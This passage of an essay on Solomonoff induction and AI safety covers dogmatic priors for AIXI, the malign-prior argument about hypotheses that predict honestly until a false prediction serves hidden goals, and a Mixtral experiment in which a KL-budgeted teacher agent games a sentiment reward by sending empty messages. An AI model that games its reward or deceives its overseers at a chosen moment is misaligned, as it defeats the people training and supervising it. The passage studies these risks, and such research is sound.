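An imitator based on W would discover its mistake on trip 2,000 if the courier were there to make the trip, but an agent that chooses its own actions may never discover such a mistake. Leike and Hutter use what they call a dogmatic prior to show this for AIXI, the agent that maximises its expected reward under a universal prior.

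Take any computable policy π, such as "always use door 1", and any universal mixture ξ of environments, with rewards between 0 and 1. Let ν be an environment that behaves just as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward for ever once the agent departs from it. For a small number ε, define a new prior

ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ.

This prior is still universal, because every environment in ξ keeps some weight. While the agent follows π, both parts of the prior make the same predictions, so ν's share of the posterior stays at 1/(1+ε). If the agent departs from π, it gets no reward in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected reward is at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε. Following π is therefore the only optimal choice as long as π's expected reward under ξ is above ε.

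With ε = 0.001, the robot is 99.9% sure that choosing any door except door 1 means zero reward for ever. Door 3 might give twice as much reward, but the robot never tries it and so never learns that its belief is wrong. This can continue for ever if door 1 keeps giving reward. If door 1 jams and the expected reward falls below 0.001, the theorem no longer guarantees that the robot will follow the policy.

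The machine that defines this prior can run the original machine's programs with an interpreter of only about ten bits. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no equivalent of the invariance theorem. In one of their examples, an agent earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets every third bit right. Under a dogmatic prior, AIXI follows π and gets the same score, though random guessing would get half the bits right. The prior doesn't constrain an agent that maximises only its next reward, because later punishments don't affect its choices.

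Forcing the agent to explore would also help. Leike and Hutter cite an agent by Tor Lattimore that does this and whose average performance approaches the best possible on any machine. But it has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be harmful or dangerous, which for the robot would include opening door 7. The hospital might prefer a dogmatic robot, provided that π was the courier's policy. The pessimistic agents that defer to a mentor work in a similar way, by avoiding the risk of permanent loss. Their designers make them avoid unprecedented events, whereas a dogmatic prior can make an agent avoid departing from any policy, good or bad.

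### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

Sterkenburg doubts that theorems about the universal prior give any reason to prefer simple rules. The theorems show that the prior learns to predict every computable source. They depend only on dominance, which requires every hypothesis to have some positive weight, regardless of which weights are larger. W gives more weight to the switching rule than to the plain one, yet it has the same guarantees as U to within ten bits.

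Sterkenburg adds that one can define the same class of priors without assuming that shorter programs have more weight. Suppose the program tape is filled by flipping a coin that shows 1 with a probability of 70%, instead of a fair coin. A program of ten 1s then has a weight of about 0.028, while a program of ten 0s, which is equally long, has a weight of about 0.000006. He cites a theorem that varying the machine gives exactly the same set of priors with this coin as with a fair one.

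Hutter defends the weights 2^-K on the grounds that no other computable weights do much better. Let w be any other set of weights that a program can compute. That program lets us give each hypothesis ν a code of about −log2 w(ν) bits, so K(ν) is at most about −log2 w(ν) plus the length of the program. Whichever hypothesis is true, the limit on total loss under the weights 2^-K therefore exceeds the limit under w by little more than the program's length. If the courier's rule changes at trip 2,000, the limit is 230 bits on U and 201 on W, a difference of 29 bits.

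Another argument for simplicity is that the weights add up to at most one, so no more than 1,000 rules can each have a weight of 1/1,000 or more. Since there are infinitely many complicated rules, any prior must give nearly all of them tiny weights. But a prior can still give a large weight to a particular complicated rule, such as "avoid door 7 until trip 2,000".

Hutter's result shows that an agent that bets on short programs will not lose much in total. The same result holds when program length is measured on W instead of U, so it does not show that the plain rule is more probable than the switching rule. To settle the dispute in Hutter's favour, someone would have to show why U is a better machine than W without appealing to the predictions we already want. Sterkenburg suspects that any such argument would be an argument for a particular inductive bias, meaning an assumption about which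 patterns are likely.

Experience can rule out some bad priors. If the hospital had records of 10,000 other couriers who passed their 2,000th trip without changing doors, it could reject a prior that predicts every courier will change then. The records would not rule out a prior that predicts the change only in this hospital.

### Hypotheses that choose their moment

The switching rules discussed so far need extra bits to specify their trigger. In 2016, Paul Christiano described a kind of hypothesis that might not need them. He argued that some of the programs with the most weight in the universal prior could contain intelligent beings who predict the record correctly until a false prediction serves their purposes. People now call this the malign-prior argument.

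The program contains only the laws of a simple universe, its starting conditions and a rule for reading output from some part of it. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* notes that a lawful universe can take very few bits to specify, as in Conway's Game of Life, where a grid of cells follows a few fixed rules. If life evolves in such a universe and its inhabitants work out that agents elsewhere may be using a universal prior to make decisions, they could make their universe output the data such an agent has seen, followed at a critical moment by a false prediction that leads the agent to act as they wish. The program doesn't need to contain the moment or the false prediction, because the inhabitants work out both.

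An honest program for the courier's log would contain the laws of our universe and directions to the hospital's computer. Restating his argument in the comments on Cohen (2021), *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano says these directions take many bits because the computer's memory is an unremarkable place in the universe. The inhabitants of the other universe could write their message where a simple reading rule would find it, for instance in the events with the highest energy. If their program were 20 bits shorter than the honest one, it would start with a million times the weight. Even a probability of only 1% that they attempt this would reduce their advantage by just 7 bits.

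Cohen objects that the inhabitants cannot observe how their universe's output is read. In his example, the reading rule consists of 80 instructions with three equally likely settings each, which makes 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits. No amount of intelligence would help the inhabitants guess the right one. Christiano accepts this limit but replies that the inhabitants could write in many places at once and ignore reading rules that nobody could influence. Cohen also doubts that sensible beings would put effort into such a gamble. He argues that if the program must specify each of their odd choices, their intelligence saves few bits.

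*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* concedes part of Christiano's case. The universal prior doesn't assume that its data comes from a decision-maker rather than, say, the inside of a star, so the honest program needs extra bits to specify this. The inhabitants' program doesn't need those bits, because they would only target decision-makers. But the post also lists obstacles. Life must evolve early, because a late date takes many bits to specify, and the inhabitants must have vast computing power and care about other universes. Moments with short descriptions also become rarer over time, so an agent that passes many of them without interference should gradually stop expecting it. The author guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

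*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* also objects that no program can compute the universal prior, so beings inside a program cannot simulate an agent that uses it exactly. A commenter on the post replies that some algorithms solve a problem far more efficiently than others. On this view, the beings would only need to understand the agent well enough to influence it.

Commenters on *Changing my mind* also disagreed about whether the limits on prediction error remove the danger. One proposed a computable version of the prior that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time, and pointed out that its total error has a similar limit. Another replied that a hypothesis with goals can wait any length of time before making its false prediction. The example of W supports this reply. If the malign program has 1,000 times the weight of the honest one when it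 makes its false prediction, the agent loses about ten bits, well within the limit, and then discards the program. That one prediction may still be enough to cause harm if the agent has already acted on it.

The limit on running time has a more direct effect, because simulating a whole universe takes too long. One commenter worries that the search would then settle on some other efficient predictor with its own prior and perhaps its own goals.

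The dispute is about which program is shorter. Christiano's side could settle it by writing down a program of the kind he describes that is shorter than every honest program for some realistic record, or his opponents could prove that any such program can be turned into a shorter honest one. Neither side does this in these exchanges. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* suggests that even a proof about Solomonoff's prior might not settle the dispute, since a similar worry applies to any powerful predictor that honestly predicts as well as it can.

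### Is an imitator safe if nothing optimises against it?

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced program trained only to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did would be a very poor imitation and easy to tell apart from the people it copied. They also reply to six arguments for the opposite conclusion, several of which involve a goal-directed reasoner inside the imitator.

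Cohen and Hutter reply to Christiano by comparing two explanations of the record. In his, the inhabitants of another universe pick an important world that they could exploit and broadcast data from it. In the other, the data comes from a randomly chosen important and exploitable world, and nobody broadcasts it. Cohen and Hutter claim that the second explanation is simpler because it leaves out the inhabitants and their strange decision to broadcast. Both explanations need the same bits to pick out our world and the place in it where the record was made. Cohen and Hutter add that if Christiano's explanation were simpler, we should also believe that some demon has been feeding us our own experiences.

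This reply succeeds only if a short program can define "important and exploitable" directly. Christiano's side has to claim that a shorter program can pick out the same worlds by letting intelligent beings evolve and using whatever they find important. Either claim could be true, and a difference of 20 bits in program length would be enough to decide between them.

Another of Cohen and Hutter's arguments applies to any hypothesis that imitates the courier until stopping would be to its advantage. Such a hypothesis needs one part to work out what the courier would do and another to decide whether to do the same. Throughout the record, the second part decides to do the same. Cohen and Hutter make the argument about neural networks. They expect training to replace the deciding part with a fixed "yes", though they hedge because this depends on the network's design. For a universal prior, the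 corresponding argument is that removing the deciding part leaves a shorter program that fits the record equally well.

The cut may not always shorten the program. If a general reasoner works out the courier's behaviour as one task among many, the program may have no separate part that contains the courier. The honest program would then have to specify the task the reasoner set itself, which could take more bits than specifying the reasoner's goals.

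Cohen and Hutter also question whether a reasoner inside an imitator would have any motive to interfere with the outside world. If its task is to make the prediction accurate, it only needs to understand how its choices affect the computation. Believing that they also affect the outside world would complicate its model without improving any prediction. This is a good argument about a reasoner that exists because it helps to predict, but it is weaker against Christiano's inhabitants, who evolved for other reasons and study other universes deliberately.

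David Krueger suggested that an imitator might learn "achieve this goal in the best possible way", because that is simpler to describe than "achieve it as a person would". Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator has to fit all of its data. They call a hypothesis that copies people in most situations and acts optimally in a few special ones "curiously cumbersome".

Yet Cohen and Hutter also helped to write the argument that an optimiser can exploit an imitator, and that argument depends on a cumbersome hypothesis of this kind, which switches to a high-scoring policy after an unprecedented event. The two positions are compatible because an imitator that only samples its actions will hardly ever make such a switch, whereas an optimiser can make the switch certain.

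Whether a robot that only samples is safe therefore depends on the prior. Under U, the chance that it uses door 7 on trip 2,000 is about one in a billion, and under W it is almost certain to do so. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is also limited to extinction and doesn't cover smaller harms. A panicking courier might carry samples through an isolation ward during a fire, so their basic argument gives no assurance that a robot won't do the same. One could test the claim for ordinary constraints by holding back the part of a long record in which a new kind of situation first arises, training the imitator on the rest, and counting how often it breaks the rules in the part held back.

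### A change of aim or a loss of skill

Wyeth (2026), in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, returns to "grue" in a reply to a comment. He discusses systems that learn from rewards and might seem to pursue them until, for example, the year changes. He asks why the new year should change a system's aims but not its abilities. He asks whether a system that generalises well enough to stay competent might also generalise well enough to keep its aim, and says he remains confused about parts of the problem.

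Program lengths give the suggestion some support. "Deliver samples quickly until trip 2,000, then deliver them late" and "deliver samples quickly until trip 2,000, then pick doors at random" need the same trigger. The first also needs a minus sign in front of the reward, and the second needs a short instruction to choose at random, so the two programs should have similar weights. An engineer who considers a sudden loss of skill on trip 2,000 very improbable should consider a sudden change of aim about as improbable.

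However, the two changes may not be equally harmful or easy to notice. A robot that picks doors at random soon attracts attention, but one that skilfully pursues the wrong aim could do a great deal of damage before anyone notices. If both changes have a probability of one in a thousand, the change of aim is the more serious risk even though it is no more likely. At one in a billion, the difference would matter only if there were an optimiser or an enormous number of robots.

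The comparison also assumes that the trigger is arbitrary, such as a counter reaching 2,000. Christiano's inhabitants cooperate until a false prediction will benefit them, and they need all their skill at that moment. They plan to change their conduct but would lose skill only by accident, so under such a hypothesis there is no reason to expect the two changes to be equally likely.

One could test Wyeth's suggestion for arbitrary triggers by training many systems on data from before a certain date, changing the date in their inputs, and counting how many lose their skill and how many keep it but pursue something else. If the second group were much larger, the suggestion would be wrong. The experiment would reveal little about a system that waits for a real advantage, unless the system mistakenly believed during the test that it had one.

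## Whether trained neural networks generalise in the same way

No robot can run the universal prior, because no program can compute it. Real robots and language models use neural networks, programs with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network predicts its data well, without measuring the length of any program. The theorems about switching rules and first fire alarms therefore apply to a network only if its training favours roughly the same hypotheses as the prior does.

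### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument in 2024 on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that was then close to the state of the art. They used the base version, which had been trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. The model wrote a student's replies in a conversation with a teacher, and it also served as the imitator that the teacher had to stay close to.

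The agent that played the teacher was a small network that took Mixtral's internal activity as input and adjusted its probabilities for the teacher's next token. Each time the student finished a reply, another model, DistilBERT, rated how positive the reply sounded on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent received this rating as its reward. The rewards added up over each 256-token conversation, so the agent could increase its total by getting more replies as well as more positive ones.

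Developers usually subtract a fixed penalty for each unit of KL divergence from the imitator. Cohen and colleagues tried this but could not find a penalty that worked. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning anything. They instead gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation and let it choose how much to use on each token. The budget grew from zero to its final value over the first half of the six million training steps.

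They trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10. One of the four earned much less reward than the others, and they discarded it as insufficiently optimised, which left six.

The agents with a budget of 20 nats learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, which DistilBERT rated as neutral, giving a reward of 0.5 each. Empty messages use very few tokens, so many of these rewards fit in one conversation, and the agents switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. A budget of 10 nats was too small to change the spacing or make every reply empty, but the agents with that budget used almost all of it to move towards silence, with moderate success.

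Cohen and colleagues then had GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model from OpenAI, compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often the model chose the first teacher in each pair, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Teachers | First one is better | First one is more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against base model | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
| 10-nat agent against base model | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 29.0% ± 5.1 |
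| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% ± 4.3 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

A larger budget thus made the teacher both worse and simpler. Few people would prefer a teacher who ignores the student, even if they distrust a language model as a judge.

### Paying once for silence

The teacher's budget use followed the same pattern as for the robot's trips through door 7 after the first alarm. The teacher used a large part of its budget on the first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral itself predicted that the teacher would stay silent, so further silence used almost none of the budget.

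Cohen and colleagues also doubled the length of the conversations to 512 tokens and kept the total budget the same. Even with half the divergence available per token, the teacher sent empty messages about as often as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more often with 20. Switching to silence uses the same amount of the budget however long the conversation lasts, and in a longer conversation more of the text comes after the switch.

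Cohen and colleagues also argue that the agents diverged more from real people than from Mixtral. An agent allowed 10 nats of divergence from Mixtral can only make a habit of something if Mixtral gives it a probability of at least e^-10, or about one in 22,000. They find it implausible that a teacher repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, Mixtral overestimates how often people behave like this, and the agent diverges from real people by more than 10 nats while staying within 10 nats of Mixtral.

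This is a guess about the training data, and it depends on the agent being silent almost every time. If an agent with 10 nats were silent in only half of its conversations, real teachers would have to be silent in fewer than one in 1.9 billion conversations for the same conclusion to follow. The agents with 20 nats were silent more reliably, but the threshold for them is still one in 485 million. Transcripts with missing lines may well be more common than that on the web.

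### What the experiment leaves untested

The argument behind Theorem 1, that an agent can switch to a high-scoring policy at little KL cost, rests on four claims:

- An imitator gives some probability to actions that the demonstrator would never take.
- An agent that seeks reward can exploit this probability.
- Policies that earn almost the highest possible reward have short descriptions.
- An imitator is especially reluctant to rule out behaviour with a short description, above all in new situations.

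Cohen and colleagues say that their experiment shows all of these except that high-scoring policies have short descriptions. Silence is simple and probably earns the highest reward, but the reward is not what makes it simple. With a different reward, the best strategy might have been an elaborate speech.

The experiment also didn't include an unprecedented event, such as a first fire alarm. The teacher fell silent in an ordinary conversation, so the result doesn't show whether Mixtral becomes more permissive after such an event. The experiment didn't vary the amount of data the imitator had, either. And a model that tends to continue any pattern it has just seen would assign a high probability to silence whether or not it favours short programs.

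Cohen and colleagues connect the result to a 2023 study by Leo Gao and colleagues, who trained models to maximise a simplified reward and measured a "real" reward alongside it. The real reward rose and then fell as the models moved away from the imitator. The Mixtral experiment suggests that it fell partly because agents allowed some KL divergence from the imitator tend to use it for simple behaviour that no demonstrator would show.

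### Do networks favour simple functions?

Ilya Sutskever has argued that neural networks generalise well because they approximate the universal prior's preference for short programs. Some of the most direct evidence comes from small networks. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studied functions with seven yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. For the hospital, the inputs could be facts about a trip, such as whether it is night or an alarm is ringing, and the output could be whether door 7 is permitted. Seven facts give 128 situations and 2^128 possible rules, or about 3 × 10^38.

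Mingard and colleagues gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The frequencies of the functions form a prior before training. They measured a function's complexity by writing its 128 outputs as a string and applying a compression method based on repetition. A function's probability fell roughly as 2^-K, where K is this measure of complexity, much as it does under the universal prior.

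The exact rate matters because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, which cancels the fall in each function's probability. A random network is therefore about as likely to compute a simple function as a complicated one, although there are vastly more complicated ones. When the researchers drew the initial weights from a wider range, the preference for simplicity weakened. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average one, but this no longer made up for the number of complicated ones.

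Next they trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the 64 training examples perfectly, and a learner that chooses among them at random does no better than chance on the test. Networks with the stronger preference for simplicity did much better than the others when the true function was simple, and both kinds did badly when it was complicated. Mingard and colleagues combined the prior with each function's fit to the data and could predict fairly well how complex the trained networks' functions would be. Training thus seems to select mainly from functions that were already common among random networks. Networks trained on two standard image datasets behaved similarly, though they were too large for the same calculations.

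This is good evidence that small networks start with a form of Occam's razor, but it doesn't show what a network would do at the first fire alarm. The calculations average over training sets drawn from all the situations, whereas the courier's log leaves out every situation with an alarm. Suppose the alarm is one of the seven facts and the log covers exactly the 64 situations without one. The rule "ignore the alarm" gives each of the other 64 situations the same answer as the matching situation without an alarm, while the rule "door 7 is permitted whenever an alarm rings" answers "yes" in all 64. Both resulting strings of answers compress well, so a preference for compressible functions does little to decide between the rules.

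The measure of complexity is also cruder than Kolmogorov complexity. A method that searches for repetition finds no pattern in the binary digits of pi, although a short program can print them. Theorem 1 requires an imitator that treats "search for the policy with the highest score" as simple, even if the resulting behaviour has no obvious pattern. A network could favour repetitive functions and still give almost no weight to a policy defined this way.

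Ebtekar and Cohen say that one can view AIXI as an idealisation of the simplicity bias in large networks. They cite Mingard and colleagues and two papers from 2024, by Buzaglo and colleagues and by Lotfi and colleagues. But Mingard and colleagues are more cautious about large models, and think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training method adds to the initial preference for simplicity.

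### Simplicity in the weights

Other researchers measure the simplicity of the weights themselves. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) estimates the algorithmic complexity of the trained weights in 100 networks and compares it with that of random weights, to test whether learning is a form of compression. But the complexity of a network's weights is a different quantity from the complexity of the rule it applies to doors, so even a network with highly compressible weights might stop following the four-door rule when an alarm rings.

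Engineers often penalise large weights during training. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) claims that, with a suitably scaled penalty, the best network compresses its data almost as well as the best explanation under a prior of 2^-K. More precisely, the ratio of the two total description lengths tends to one as the tasks' complexity grows without limit.

Even when the ratio is close to one, the difference in bits can be large. If the best explanation takes 10,000 bits and the network's takes 1% more, the difference is 100 bits. Only 30 bits separated the plain four-door rule from the rule that lapses when an alarm rings, so a network could satisfy the theorem and still learn the wrong rule. The theorem also concerns the network with the lowest possible penalised error, which ordinary training may not find.

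### Networks trained on random programs

One can also train a network to approximate the universal prior directly. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues generated random programs, ran each for a limited number of steps, and trained networks to predict the output symbol by symbol. A network that minimises its average loss on such data predicts like a Bayesian mixture of the programs, weighted by their frequency in the training data. As the limits on program length and running time grow, this mixture approaches the normalised universal prior. A trained network will predict this way only if it can represent the mixture and training finds that solution. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic.

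Testing how close real networks come to a Bayesian mixture requires a case in which someone can compute the ideal predictions. One study used sources in which each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. A method called context tree weighting computes the exact mixture over such sources, up to a chosen depth. The largest transformers, the type of network behind most language models, matched its predictions on sequences of 256 symbols. So did the largest LSTMs, an older type that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. The LSTMs also generalised to sequences of 1,024 symbols. Large transformers trained on the outputs of random programs did well on other prediction tasks.

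These results show that ordinary networks can learn to predict like a Bayesian mixture, at least in fairly simple cases. However, the limit on running time keeps the results of a long search for a high-scoring policy out of the training data, so nothing in training leads the network to give such a search any weight.

A language model trains mostly on text that people wrote. If its training were ideal, the weights in its mixture would reflect how often each kind of text occurs, not the length of the program needed to produce it. The probability that an imitator built from such a model gives to the courier switching permanently to door 7 after an alarm would then depend on how often similar changes of habit occur in its data. That probability could be higher or lower than the one in a billion that corresponds to a 30-bit switch.

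### Small average errors and rare situations

Real training only approximates the ideal mixture. In their October 2026 preprint, *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng calculate how much this matters. They used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs, which they say they checked and revised.

Let η be the amount, in bits per sequence, by which the network's average loss exceeds that of the ideal mixture. The network's total squared error, averaged over all sources by their prior weights, exceeds the mixture's by at most 0.69η. But for a single source with prior weight w, the excess can be of order η/w. Li and Teng prove that this limit is tight, up to a constant factor, for infinitely many computable sources.

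The proof uses the fact that mistakes after a very rare history hardly affect the average loss. If a history has probability q under the mixture, replacing the network's next N predictions after it with coin flips raises the average loss by at most qN bits when there are two possible symbols. If q is one in a billion, a network's average loss could be within 0.001 bits of the ideal even if its next million predictions after that history were coin flips. A robot with excellent average predictions could therefore guess at random after its first alarm.

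The theorem shows that such a failure is compatible with a low average loss, but not that training produces it. Safety guarantees for universal predictors may therefore not carry over to an approximation in rare situations. The theorem also weakens the argument that an optimiser will find a simple switch, because a network that approximates the mixture on average may give switching hypotheses far less weight than the mixture does. Li and Teng note that a network trained on finite data, unlike a universal mixture, can give zero probability to an event that never appeared in the data. For the robot, that event could be the courier using the correct fire exit.

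Li and Teng's analysis suggests adding training data about important but rare situations. The limit on the extra error, compared with an ideal predictor designed only for those situations, then depends on their share of the training data, however rare they are in life. With η at 0.001 bits, raising the share of sequences with a first alarm from one in a billion to one in 100 lowers the limit on the extra total squared error from about 700,000 to about 6. A hospital could provide such data with fire drills or simulated alarms, but only for emergencies that someone has thought of. Li and Teng also leave open whether their finite-data guarantees extend to sequences longer than those in training, which a robot that works for years would eventually face.

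### When the simple rule is a shortcut

A preference for simple functions can cause failures in new situations. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a hard problem probably relies on a superficial feature that happens to work in the training data. Suppose doors 1 to 4 have lamps above them and the other doors don't. A robot with a camera might learn "use doors with a lamp", which fits the whole log and may be easier to compute than recognising four particular doors. If an electrician later puts a lamp above door 7, the robot will treat that door as permitted.

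The paper proposes using a small network, which can learn only simple solutions, to detect shortcuts in the data. If the network does well on a problem that ought to be hard, the data probably contain a shortcut. This is a sensible test for recognising objects in photographs but less useful for constraints, because many real constraints are simple. A small network would also do well on the courier's log if the true rule were "doors 1 to 4".

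Mingard and colleagues' results are compatible with this argument because a shortcut is also a simple function. Networks may favour simple functions, much as the universal prior does, and still learn the wrong constraint if the simplest function that fits the log is not the hospital's rule.

### From ideal agents to current training

AIXI plans with explicit models of its environment, whereas most practical reinforcement learning agents learn directly how much reward each action will bring or which action to take. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, narrow this gap with AIQI, an agent that applies a Bayesian mixture to predictions of its own future reward. They prove that its expected reward eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible, provided the correct predictor is among its hypotheses. They also report experiments with a computable approximation.

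AIQI would be a poor choice for the hospital because it takes random actions at a fixed rate for ever. If it chose one of the ten doors at random on 1% of trips, it would try door 7 about once in 1,000 trips, or once every 20 days, even if it had learned that the door was a bad choice.

How far the Mixtral result applies to a language model depends on how its developers trained it. In the 2025 version of their paper, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models at the time were agents with a KL penalty relative to a predictive model. Training methods change quickly, so this may not describe later models. If developers drop the penalty, nothing keeps an agent close to the predictive model's behaviour, so it no longer needs to find a way to depart from that behaviour while incurring little penalty.

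Cohen and colleagues propose limiting KL divergence from a pessimistic imitator, but there is less evidence for this remedy than for the problem it addresses. In 2024, they wrote that finding a practical approximation of such an imitator was an open question, and they called for a major industry effort to build one. Anyone could download an ordinary imitator like Mixtral, but the researchers had no pessimistic one on which to repeat the experiment.
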